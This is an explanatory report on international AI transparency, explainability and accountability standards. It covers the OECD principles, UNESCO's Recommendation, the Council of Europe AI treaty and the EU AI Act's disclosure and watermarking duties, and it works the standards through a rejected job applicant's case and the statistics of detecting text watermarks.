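# International AI transparency and explainability standards and their role in accountability

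## What transparency, explainability and accountability mean, and who sets the rules

AI transparency and explainability standards are principles, laws and technical documents under which organisations should disclose facts about the artificial intelligence they build or use, and give reasons for what it produces. Governments, international bodies and engineers' associations write them. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) observes that policy writers often present transparency as a means to accountability, on the reasoning that if people can find out what a system did and who was behind it, they can make somebody answer for it.

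The demand for transparency spread quickly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, collected 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, followed by justice and fairness with 68. The count of 73 is generous because the reviewers included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency. The guidelines also differed widely on what to disclose, from source code and the use of data to the limits of the system and investments in AI. Responsibility, which included accountability, appeared in only 60 documents, so at least 13 mentioned transparency but not responsibility or accountability.

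### Three properties that come apart

Transparency means making information about an AI system, how it was made and how it is used available to people who have a use for it. This can be almost any information, such as the supplier's name, the error rate, the source of the training data, or the fact that AI is involved. Explainability is a narrower property of a system that lets someone state the reasons for its outputs in terms a given person can understand. Both definitions stay close to ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a draft specification from the two standards bodies' joint AI committee. The same draft treats interpretability as a property of the model itself, meaning that a person can follow its criteria and decision process by looking at its structure. A list of ten rules is interpretable in this sense,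 but a model with millions of numerical parameters usually isn't, even to someone who can see all of them.

The draft also distinguishes two kinds of "black box". A closed box is one from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one whose reasoning nobody can work out from the model, however much access they have. If a company publishes every parameter of a large neural network, the model is no longer closed but is still opaque, so it is transparent in that respect but not interpretable. A recruiter's secret points table, with two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, is closed but not opaque, because candidates never see it but anyone who did would understand it immediately.

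Explainability can be separate from both. A separate program can probe an opaque model and report which inputs most influenced one output, a technique known as post-hoc explanation. This gives the candidate reasons, even though nobody can read the model and the candidate has learned nothing about who built it or how often it errs. Conversely, a model that a statistician can follow line by line may come with no reasons that a layperson would understand.

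In the ISO/IEC draft, an "explanation" can be either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not they affected it. For example, "too little experience" might be sufficient grounds for rejecting a candidate even if the actual cause was their postcode. Someone deciding whether to challenge a rejection needs to know which kind of explanation they have received.

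The definitions of these terms are far from settled. In the *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, transparency concerns whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance, and interpretability concerns whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. Neither matches the ISO/IEC usage. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a pilot study whose ratings took a good deal of judgement, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven texts, including the EU's AI Act, and found no two with a fully compatible idea of transparency. The readers best equipped to act on a disclosure were also left out most often, which bears directly on accountability. All seven texts called for information to suit its audience and included end users, but only four explicitly mentioned testing or auditing organisations, and only two, the AI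 Act and a German specification, dealt specifically with regulators.

### Accountability as a relation

The most useful definition of accountability for this subject comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

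The definition excludes cases where an organisation is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, because it is then under no duty. It also excludes statements made to the world at large rather than to a particular forum, and statements that nobody can question. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, distinguishes being held to account from the non-committal supply of information. He counts fines, forced resignations, vetoes and damaging publicity as consequences, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act.

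By this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. Bovens regards open government and freedom of information as important prerequisites because they may give a forum the information it needs, but publishing a document does not guarantee that any specific forum will examine it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) also warns that people use the word "accountability" for both a virtue and a mechanism. A company that lists accountability among its values is claiming the virtue, but whether anyone can call it to account is a separate question about institutions.

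Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, so applying his idea of accountability to private software companies needs some care. A minister answers to parliament, but it may be unclear which forum, if any, a company answers to when it sells a scoring tool to other companies.

### One rejected application

An employer might reject a job candidate after a CV-screening tool bought from a software company gives the application a low score. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The candidate is neither, and Genovesi and colleagues use job candidates as a standard example of affected non-users, people affected by a system they never operate.

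| Who | What they could learn | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That a tool scored the CV; the main reasons for the score | Correct a mistake, ask for a human to look again, complain or sue |
| Employer | The tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the applicants it handles badly | Choose another tool, overrule a score, make a claim against the supplier |
| Regulator | Technical documents, logs, results for different groups of applicants | Question both companies, order changes, impose a fine |
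| Tool's developer | Complaints and errors that employers report back | Find the fault, repair it, warn other customers |
| Public | Which employers use such tools, and with what overall results | Investigate, campaign, press legislators for new rules |

Suppose the tool marks down applicants for gaps in employment, and so rejects parents returning to work more often than others. A notice that AI was used in the screening would not reveal this. A statement of reasons might mention the gap, but a candidate cannot see a pattern from a single case. The employer could find the pattern by comparing its applicants, and the developer by comparing results across many employers. Neither has much incentive to look, but the regulator can demand the figures.

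The result of Bovens's test differs for each pair in the table. The applicant can question the employer but has little power to impose consequences without a court or regulator. The regulator comes closest to a complete forum. Members of the public can read and protest, but neither company has to answer them unless a law requires it. The employer and the developer are both actors, and each can blame the other, because the employer did not build the tool and the developer did not make the hiring decision. Documentation that passes between them makes it harder to shift blame because it records what each knew.

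### Who writes the rules, and with what force

The texts that call for such disclosures differ greatly in legal force, and principles have the least. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, has issued AI principles. So have UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the G7 group of large advanced economies. A government or company that ignores these principles risks criticism but no legal penalty. They can still shape law. Genovesi and colleagues, for example, count the OECD's work among the central papers in the development of the AI Act.

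A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Companies have no direct duties under it, and each ratifying state must implement it through its own law and practice. A statute can impose duties on companies themselves. The EU AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and breaches can lead to fines.

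Legislators wrote much of the AI Act in general terms and left the engineering detail to technical standards. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, publish international standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. ISO and IEC also issue technical specifications, a lighter form for subjects where methods are still developing, and they chose that form for their guidance on explainability. IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes its own standards, including one on handling ethical concerns during system design. All of these documents are voluntary, but a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract.

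Europe has a further category, the harmonised standard. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to draft a standard to support a law, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption comes from the citation, so although ISO/IEC 12792 is also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025, that status alone would not give a company the presumption.

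A code of practice has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Under the AI Act, codes cover general-purpose models (models, such as large language models, that can do many tasks and go into many products) and the marking of AI-generated content. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, states in its recitals that these codes have "limited legal effect" and do not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. A model provider that signs a code may still rely on it to show compliance if the code has been officially assessed as adequate.

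### The AI Act's structure and calendar

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use as sensitive, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Others fall under Annex I because they are products that EU safety law already regulates, or safety parts of such products. If a provider judges that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, the system can in some cases be exempt from the high-risk category, but the provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.

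Article 50 adds transparency duties that depend on what a system does, whatever its level of risk. For example, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. One product can fall under several of these sets of rules. If the CV-screening tool also interviews candidates through a chatbot, Article 50 applies alongside the high-risk rules. If the developer built the tool on another company's language model, that company must give the developer information about the model.

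The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. By late 2025 the harmonised standards were not ready, and many member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the high-risk rules back by 16 months for the Annex III uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that most of Article 50 kept its original date. The dates below come from the amended text and from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

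| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models (older models have until 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50, including marking of output by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
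| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), including those for hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (Annex I) |

In December 2026, the rejected candidate has to be told that a chatbot interviewer is AI, but the high-risk duties for the tool that scored the CV do not apply for another year. If the developer has put even one unit of a tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules do not apply to that tool until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling copies in the meantime. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for those used by private employers. How much it matters will depend on what regulators count as a significant change, since companies often update this software. Until the rules apply to the tool, the candidate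 has to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

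## What the international principles and the AI treaty commit their signatories to

Governments have made their main international commitments on AI transparency in three texts. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in 2024, covers transparency and explainability in Principle 1.3 and accountability in Principle 1.5. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, has several paragraphs on each subject. The third text is the Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention on AI and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024.

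The OECD regards its recommendations as political commitments and expects adhering governments to do their best to implement them. UNESCO recommends that its member states apply its text "on a voluntary basis". Only the treaty can legally bind states, and it leaves companies' duties to national legislation.

| | OECD Principles 1.3 and 1.5 | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
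| Who should inform | Anyone with an active role in making or running an AI system | Companies and public bodies that build or use AI | Whoever national law makes responsible; the state must see that such rules exist |
| Whom | Users, workers and others affected | Users and people subject to AI-informed decisions | Authorised bodies, affected people "where appropriate", and people interacting with AI |
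| About what | AI's involvement, its capabilities and limits, the factors and logic behind an output | AI's involvement, the reasons for a decision, in serious cases code or datasets | AI's involvement, AI-generated content, systems that could significantly affect human rights |
| When | No fixed time | On request, or together with the decision if its effects are lasting or serious | No fixed time, but people must be able to contest the decision |
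| Main limits | Context, state of the art, feasibility, usefulness | Context and impact; privacy, safety and security | Context and risk; thresholds that each state interprets |
| If nobody informs them | No penalty | No penalty, but governments should create means of enforcement and redress | Complaint to a national authority; penalties depend on national law |

### The OECD principles

Principle 1.3 applies to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in a system's life, from design to retirement. In the hiring example, the software company and the employer are both AI actors. The candidate belongs to the wider group of stakeholders, which includes anyone a system affects. AI actors should act "according to their respective roles", but the principle does not divide the work between them, so each company could expect the other to do the explaining.

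AI actors should give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do, and tell them when they are interacting with one. They should also help affected people understand an output, and give anyone it harms the information to challenge it. The 2024 revision changed these last two commitments. *AI Transparency* (Sebastião and Dias, 2025) quotes the 2019 wording, under which people harmed by an outcome should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The present wording offers plain information to everyone affected, harmed or not, and adds data sources and processes to the list, but AI actors need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". The commitment on challenges has no such exception, but it no longer specifies what the information should contain. A rejected job candidate could therefore ask for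 whatever they need to dispute the decision, and the employer could reply that explaining the tool's logic was not feasible.

Under the OECD's commentary on the clause, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction. It does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. According to the commentary, explainability can reduce accuracy, because a developer may have to reduce the variables to a number that people can follow. It can also harm privacy or security, and its cost may burden small firms most. To explain an outcome, an AI actor can give the main factors in the decision or say why two similar-looking cases came out differently. For example, an employer might tell a rejected candidate why the tool favoured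 somebody with the same degree.

Under Principle 1.5, AI actors are accountable for whether their systems work properly and for respecting the other principles. The 2024 revision expanded its commitment to traceability, under which AI actors should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. Any later explanation depends on such records. An employer with no record of which version of the tool scored a CV could not account for the score months afterwards. But Principle 1.5 does not specify who may make an inquiry or what follows from a bad answer, so in Bovens's terms it describes an actor without a forum. An OECD committee must report on progress within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that, but these reports concern the Recommendation as a whole.

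### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's text offers individuals more. It says people should know when AI has made or informed a decision, and should be able to ask the company or public body for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should have access to the reasons and be able to make their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". For the rejected candidate, that would be someone who could reopen the application rather than only repeat the result. Neither the OECD principles nor the treaty provides for such a reviewer.

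A "meaningful explanation" should accompany a decision without a request, unless the effects on the end user are short-lived, easy to undo or otherwise minor. A refused loan would probably require one, but a poor film recommendation would not. The words "end user" create a difficulty in the hiring case, because the employer uses the screening tool and the candidate is only affected by it. On a literal reading, the candidate would have to ask for reasons under the more general paragraph.

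UNESCO also goes further than the OECD on what organisations may have to disclose. Where AI poses a serious threat to human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". UNESCO argues on legal as well as ethical grounds that, without enough information, courts cannot apply liability rules properly and people may lose their right to a fair trial or an effective remedy. It therefore accepts that a lack of transparency limits where organisations can lawfully use a system, which leaves open the option of not using it at all.

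The right level of transparency and explainability depends on context and impact, and both may need to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. But UNESCO's member states also agreed that any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. An organisation that cited security to withhold the reasons for a decision would therefore need to show more than that security was relevant, at least where withholding them restricted somebody's rights.

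Much of the text is advice to governments. They should set clear transparency requirements, introduce "enforceable transparency protocols" that cover information of public interest held by private entities, and make sure someone investigates harms and provides redress. Ethical impact assessments should include external review and, where appropriate, be open to the public. Audits and whistle-blower protection should support accountability, and legal responsibility should always rest with people or organisations, never with the AI system. A government that followed this advice would create binding duties at home. UNESCO can help, for example with a method for assessing a country's readiness, but it cannot compel a government to act.

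### The treaty's articles

According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters took account of both recommendations and of the G7's Hiroshima process for developers of advanced AI. They also took the binding treaty's definition of an AI system from a non-binding OECD text. The explanatory report is a guide to the treaty's meaning but not an authoritative interpretation of it.

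Article 8 obliges each state to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", including requirements for identifying AI-generated content. Article 9 obliges it to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both articles require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can rely on existing law if that law is adequate. The explanatory report describes accountability as inseparable from transparency, because people can assign responsibility more easily when they understand how a system works. Disclosure alone does not achieve accountability under Article 9, which also requires liability rules, procedures for contesting decisions and clear lines of responsibility.

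The most specific duties on information are in Article 14, on remedies. They cover AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and they work in stages:

1. Someone must document relevant information about the system and how people use it.
2. Bodies with a legal right to that information must receive it, and so must affected people "where appropriate and applicable".
3. The information must be sufficient for affected people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, where relevant, to contest the use of the system at all.
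4. The people concerned must have an effective way to complain to the authorities.

Article 14 requires information that a person can use to challenge a decision, whereas Article 8 requires only that information be adequate. If a city council in a state bound by the treaty used the screening tool, a notice that "we use AI in recruitment" would not meet the Article 14 standard if the candidate could not use it to challenge the decision. Nor would a thousand pages of technical documents if they did not help the candidate show what went wrong.

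The candidate's case would first have to involve a tool capable of "significantly" affecting human rights and a decision at least "substantially informed" by it. The explanatory report leaves both judgements to each state, within the limits of human rights law, so states could settle the same case differently. The report lists recruitment among the uses whose effects could amount to human rights violations, but if a recruiter looked at the score and then read every CV in full, the council might argue that the tool had not substantially informed the rejection.

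Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. One example in the explanatory report is human review before or after the decision. States must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with AI instead of a human. This duty to try depends on context. A chatbot on a government website would probably call for a notice. The drafters did not mean to require one where the use of AI is obvious, or where a notice would defeat the system's purpose, as in some police work.

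Much of this information would have to come from records covered by Article 16. States must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring and documenting actual and potential effects and, where appropriate, testing the system before first use and after significant changes. The explanatory report suggests, but does not require, that organisations publish reports of harm and give independent auditors access to parts of a system. If a council never tested whether its tool gave different results for different groups, neither a regulator nor a candidate could obtain the test results later.

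States need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although other international law still applies to those activities. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### What the qualifiers allow

None of these texts calls for maximum transparency. The OECD calls for "meaningful information", UNESCO for an "appropriate" level and the treaty for "adequate" requirements. The treaty's explanatory report explains that even a system's designers often cannot readily trace how it reached a particular outcome, so transparency is a matter of degree. The report also says states should balance disclosure against interests such as privacy, trade secrets, national security and judicial independence.

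Such limits are reasonable, because a company should not have to publish other applicants' CVs to explain a rejection. Their effect on accountability depends on who applies them, and a broad exception is less of a concern when an independent body can question its use. Under the OECD principles, the company that holds the information can decide that an explanation would not be feasible or useful, and nobody has a formal role in checking that decision. UNESCO wants governments to set requirements that take account of feasibility, the audience and the intended use. States that join the treaty must make similar judgements and also set up independent bodies to oversee compliance.

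All three texts also set something like a minimum by linking information to the ability to challenge an outcome, and the treaty makes this link a legal duty. The treaty does not guarantee that every affected person receives the information directly. Article 14 calls for disclosure to them only "where appropriate", and the explanatory report accepts exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to contest decisions, and it is hard to see how a job candidate could do so if a state lets the employer withhold the facts the candidate needs.

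Differences in wording can also change how much an organisation has to explain. In the OECD's commentary, explainability means enabling affected people to understand how an outcome came about. UNESCO's definition also covers how each "algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the result. The treaty's explanatory report defines explainability as being able to give understandable reasons, subject to technical feasibility, and suggests that a list of factors could be enough in some cases. The developer of a large neural network might be able to list the influential factors but not explain what every component contributed. That list could then meet the OECD's definition but not UNESCO's.

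Sebastião and Dias compared the OECD's 2019 text, the AI Act, a Chinese AI development plan from 2017 and the US government's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They searched for "transparency", "accountability", "responsibility" and related forms, then sorted the surrounding passages by theme and by type of accountability. "Soft" accountability relies on voluntary means, such as codes and public reports, while "hard" accountability includes sanctions or compensation. The OECD, Chinese and US texts lacked hard accountability. Only the AI Act clearly assigned responsibility for transparency to specific actors, by placing duties on providers and deployers. They also found that, overall, the four texts focus more on the results and effects of AI systems than on how the systems work.

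The result on sanctions is easy to confirm from the documents, and the OECD's 2024 revision did not change it. The result on emphasis is weaker because it rests on the researchers' own reading and on a search for three words, which could miss passages about notices or appeals. They also stopped trying to rate the required information as clear or "fuzzy", partly because they could not do so consistently. They did not examine UNESCO's Recommendation or the treaty. By their definitions, UNESCO's text is soft, although it encourages governments to introduce hard accountability. The treaty falls between soft and hard because it requires remedies and oversight but leaves the choice of sanctions to each state.

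### How the treaty reaches private companies

Private companies build and run many of the systems that affect people, and the treaty gives states a choice about how to deal with these companies. Under Article 3(1)(a), a state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so it would cover both a city council that screens applicants with AI and a contractor that does the screening for the council.

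Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, including hiring by an ordinary company, and requires the state to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The state can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The explanatory report confirms that the duty to address the risks is binding but that the measures can be administrative or even voluntary. Two job candidates rejected by the same tool could therefore have different protection if a public authority used it for one and a private employer used it for the other.

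Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, includes differing declarations from Norway, Ukraine and the EU on how they will deal with private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will implement the AI Act to apply the principles and obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and says other EU law may also contribute.

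The treaty therefore adds no separate rules for companies in the EU. A job candidate's protection under it against a private employer will depend largely on the AI Act, whose high-risk rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. If the EU weakened those rules, it would still have to meet its treaty obligations, and other parties to the treaty could raise the matter with it. The candidate, however, would have to seek a remedy under EU or national law.

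### Ratification and enforcement

Albania signed the AI treaty on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. The treaty's duties bind signatories only after they ratify, accept or approve it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only one when Overheid.nl recorded the treaty's status in October 2026.

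The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. No EU country had signed separately by October, so the three will most likely come from signatories outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in late October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027, so the rejected candidate cannot rely on it directly in December 2026.

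Once the treaty is in force, each party will have to report on its measures to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, which the explanatory report describes as not legally binding. States must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty creates no court, fines or international complaints procedure for individuals. Internationally, a government that did little would have to explain itself to other governments, and the main consequence would be criticism.

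Stronger oversight is meant to come from within each state, which must give an independent body the powers, expertise and resources to do its work. A legal analysis that shares the treaty's name, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles, including transparency and accountability, can guide the development of human rights standards. If national judges accept that argument, they could use the principles to interpret existing rights, such as the right to an effective remedy.

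## Telling people that AI is involved: notices, labels and watermarks

The AI treaty requires states only to try to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act turns that aim into four duties for companies and public bodies. Most of these duties have applied since August 2026. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts.

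| What the duty covers | Who must act | What they must do | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact with people, Article 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Obvious cases; crime-fighting systems authorised by law, except those the public uses to report crimes |
| Synthetic sound, images, video and text, Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark the output in a machine-readable way and make the mark detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; crime-fighting systems authorised by law |
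| Emotion recognition, and sorting people by physical traits, Article 50(3) | Deployer | Tell the people exposed that the system is operating | Lawful use against crime |
| Deepfakes, and some texts on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | Use against crime authorised by law; for text, human review plus editorial responsibility; a lighter duty for art, satire and fiction |

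### What each duty requires

A provider does not meet its duty to inform people by mentioning a chatbot only in the terms and conditions, or by just calling it an "assistant". The European Commission also interprets the exemption for obvious cases narrowly, so it applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. A coding tool sold only to professional developers could qualify, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website would not. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, though AI companions and systems that give financial advice will probably need to repeat it.

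In the hiring example, the tool that scored the CV does not interact with the candidate, so Article 50(1) does not cover it. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require employers to tell candidates when a high-risk tool helps to make decisions about them.

The marking duty depends on how much a system changes its material. The Commission exempts grammar correction, translation and the colouring of black-and-white photographs, but summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the style and meaning of a text. Software code and messages that only machines read are also exempt. The Act also requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks.

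Article 50(3) requires a shop that uses cameras to guess customers' ages or emotions to tell them. It does not require the shop to explain why it uses the system, although data protection law may. A notice does not make an unlawful system lawful, and the Act largely bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered sound, image or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets this to cover anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic depiction of an invented person can be a deepfake, but a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. An advertiser that uses a deepfake of a celebrity endorsing its product must label it. Someone who posts a deepfake for purely personal reasons does not have to label it, but the provider of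 the software used to make it must still mark the file.

The duty to label AI text covers published writing on subjects such as politics, health and the economy. A publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking facts, so a spell-check does not count. Most newspapers already have editors who can meet these conditions, so the duty will fall mainly on publishers that release AI text unchecked.

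Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

### The code of practice

Article 50 does not specify how to mark or label content, but companies can follow a voluntary code that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

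The Act requires marking methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states that no single technique currently achieves all four for most content. Providers that sign the code must therefore mark images, sound, video and documents such as PDFs in two ways, with digitally signed metadata, which records in the file that AI made or altered it, and with an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The watermark should survive a screenshot, which loses the metadata. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark.

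Signatories must also offer a free detector, although smaller providers may charge people who use it heavily. They can restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable and could mislead the public. They must keep the metadata on uploaded files as far as is feasible, and they may not offer tools designed to defeat the marks. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together in some way, so that a fact-checker does not have to try each company's detector in turn.

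The code does not set a maximum error rate for detectors. Until common benchmarks exist, signatories can rely on their own tests, subject to review by the authorities. Souverain (2025) had already noted in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that the variety of watermarks makes it hard to turn the Act's four requirements into measurable tests. A regulator can check whether a company tested its detector, but has no agreed limit for deciding whether, for example, one false alarm in a thousand is too many.

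Deployers that sign must label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text with an icon based on the letters "AI". People must be able to see the icon on first exposure without clicking anything. Audio-only content can instead begin with a short spoken disclaimer. The EU offers free icons with the words "generated" or "modified", because explicit words made the labels clearer and easier to notice in user tests in several member states. Bontcheva and colleagues give no figures for these tests. Deployers can label an evidently artistic work in the credits or on an exhibition ticket.

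Companies can also comply without signing the code, but the European Commission expects those that do not sign to explain their methods, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It warns that they may receive more requests for information.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and usually picks one partly at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a way to hide a pattern in these choices. Providers may now use different schemes, but this one shows the principle clearly:

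1. Before the model picks a token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the model's vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ.
3. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If several words would fit, the model is now more likely to pick a green one. If only one word fits, the model will usually still pick it.
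4. Later, a detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

In a text of T tokens, someone writing without the watermark should use about γT green tokens by chance. If the detector counts G, it calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected figure. If γ is 0.5 and a text has 130 green tokens out of 200, then z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Only about one ordinary text in 75,000 would reach 130. A text with 13 green tokens out of 20 has the same green share, 65%, but its z is only (13 − 10)/√5, or about 1.3. About one ordinary text in eight would score at least that high, so the result is almost useless as evidence.

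A text needs about 178 tokens for z to reach 4 if 65% of them are green, and 400 if 60% are. The percentage depends partly on the subject, because a model has more choice of tokens when it writes a poem than when it lists chemical formulas.

Editing weakens the pattern too. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens and the new ones are green only by chance, the expected green count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to about 2.1. The text would have to be four times as long to bring z back to 4.2. This fits Adobe's description of follow-up research by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which found that watermarks could survive paraphrasing by people or machines, but that reliable detection sometimes required much more text.

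The code of practice exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. According to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Bontcheva said that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The code's own glossary, however, bases the threshold on detection. It says that shorter texts often cannot carry a watermark "even with a basic level of reliability", and that the threshold should fall as methods improve. The glossary is the better authority because it is part of what companies signed, and the arithmetic above supports its explanation. The formula does not single out 200 tokens, though, and the exact number depends on the method.

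### Claude's watermark and the dispute over quality

On 14 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google has used SynthID on text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

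Some users objected that a watermark must make the writing worse because it influences the choice of words. The objection applies more directly to the green-list scheme, which changes the odds to favour certain words. Claude's watermark instead changes the source of the randomness. The key and the preceding words determine which of the plausible words Claude picks, so the favoured word changes with the context. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are just as varied, but anyone who knows the digits can recognise the sequence afterwards.

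The best evidence on how watermarking affects quality comes from Google. It tested SynthID-Text on almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated the watermarked ones as highly as the others, according to CEPA, a policy research institute. In a separate controlled study, raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also found no effect in its own tests, but it gives no figures. The size of Google's test makes a substantial loss of quality unlikely, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are crude and could miss a slight loss in specialised writing, such as poetry. The test also used Gemini, so it is only indirect evidence about Claude.

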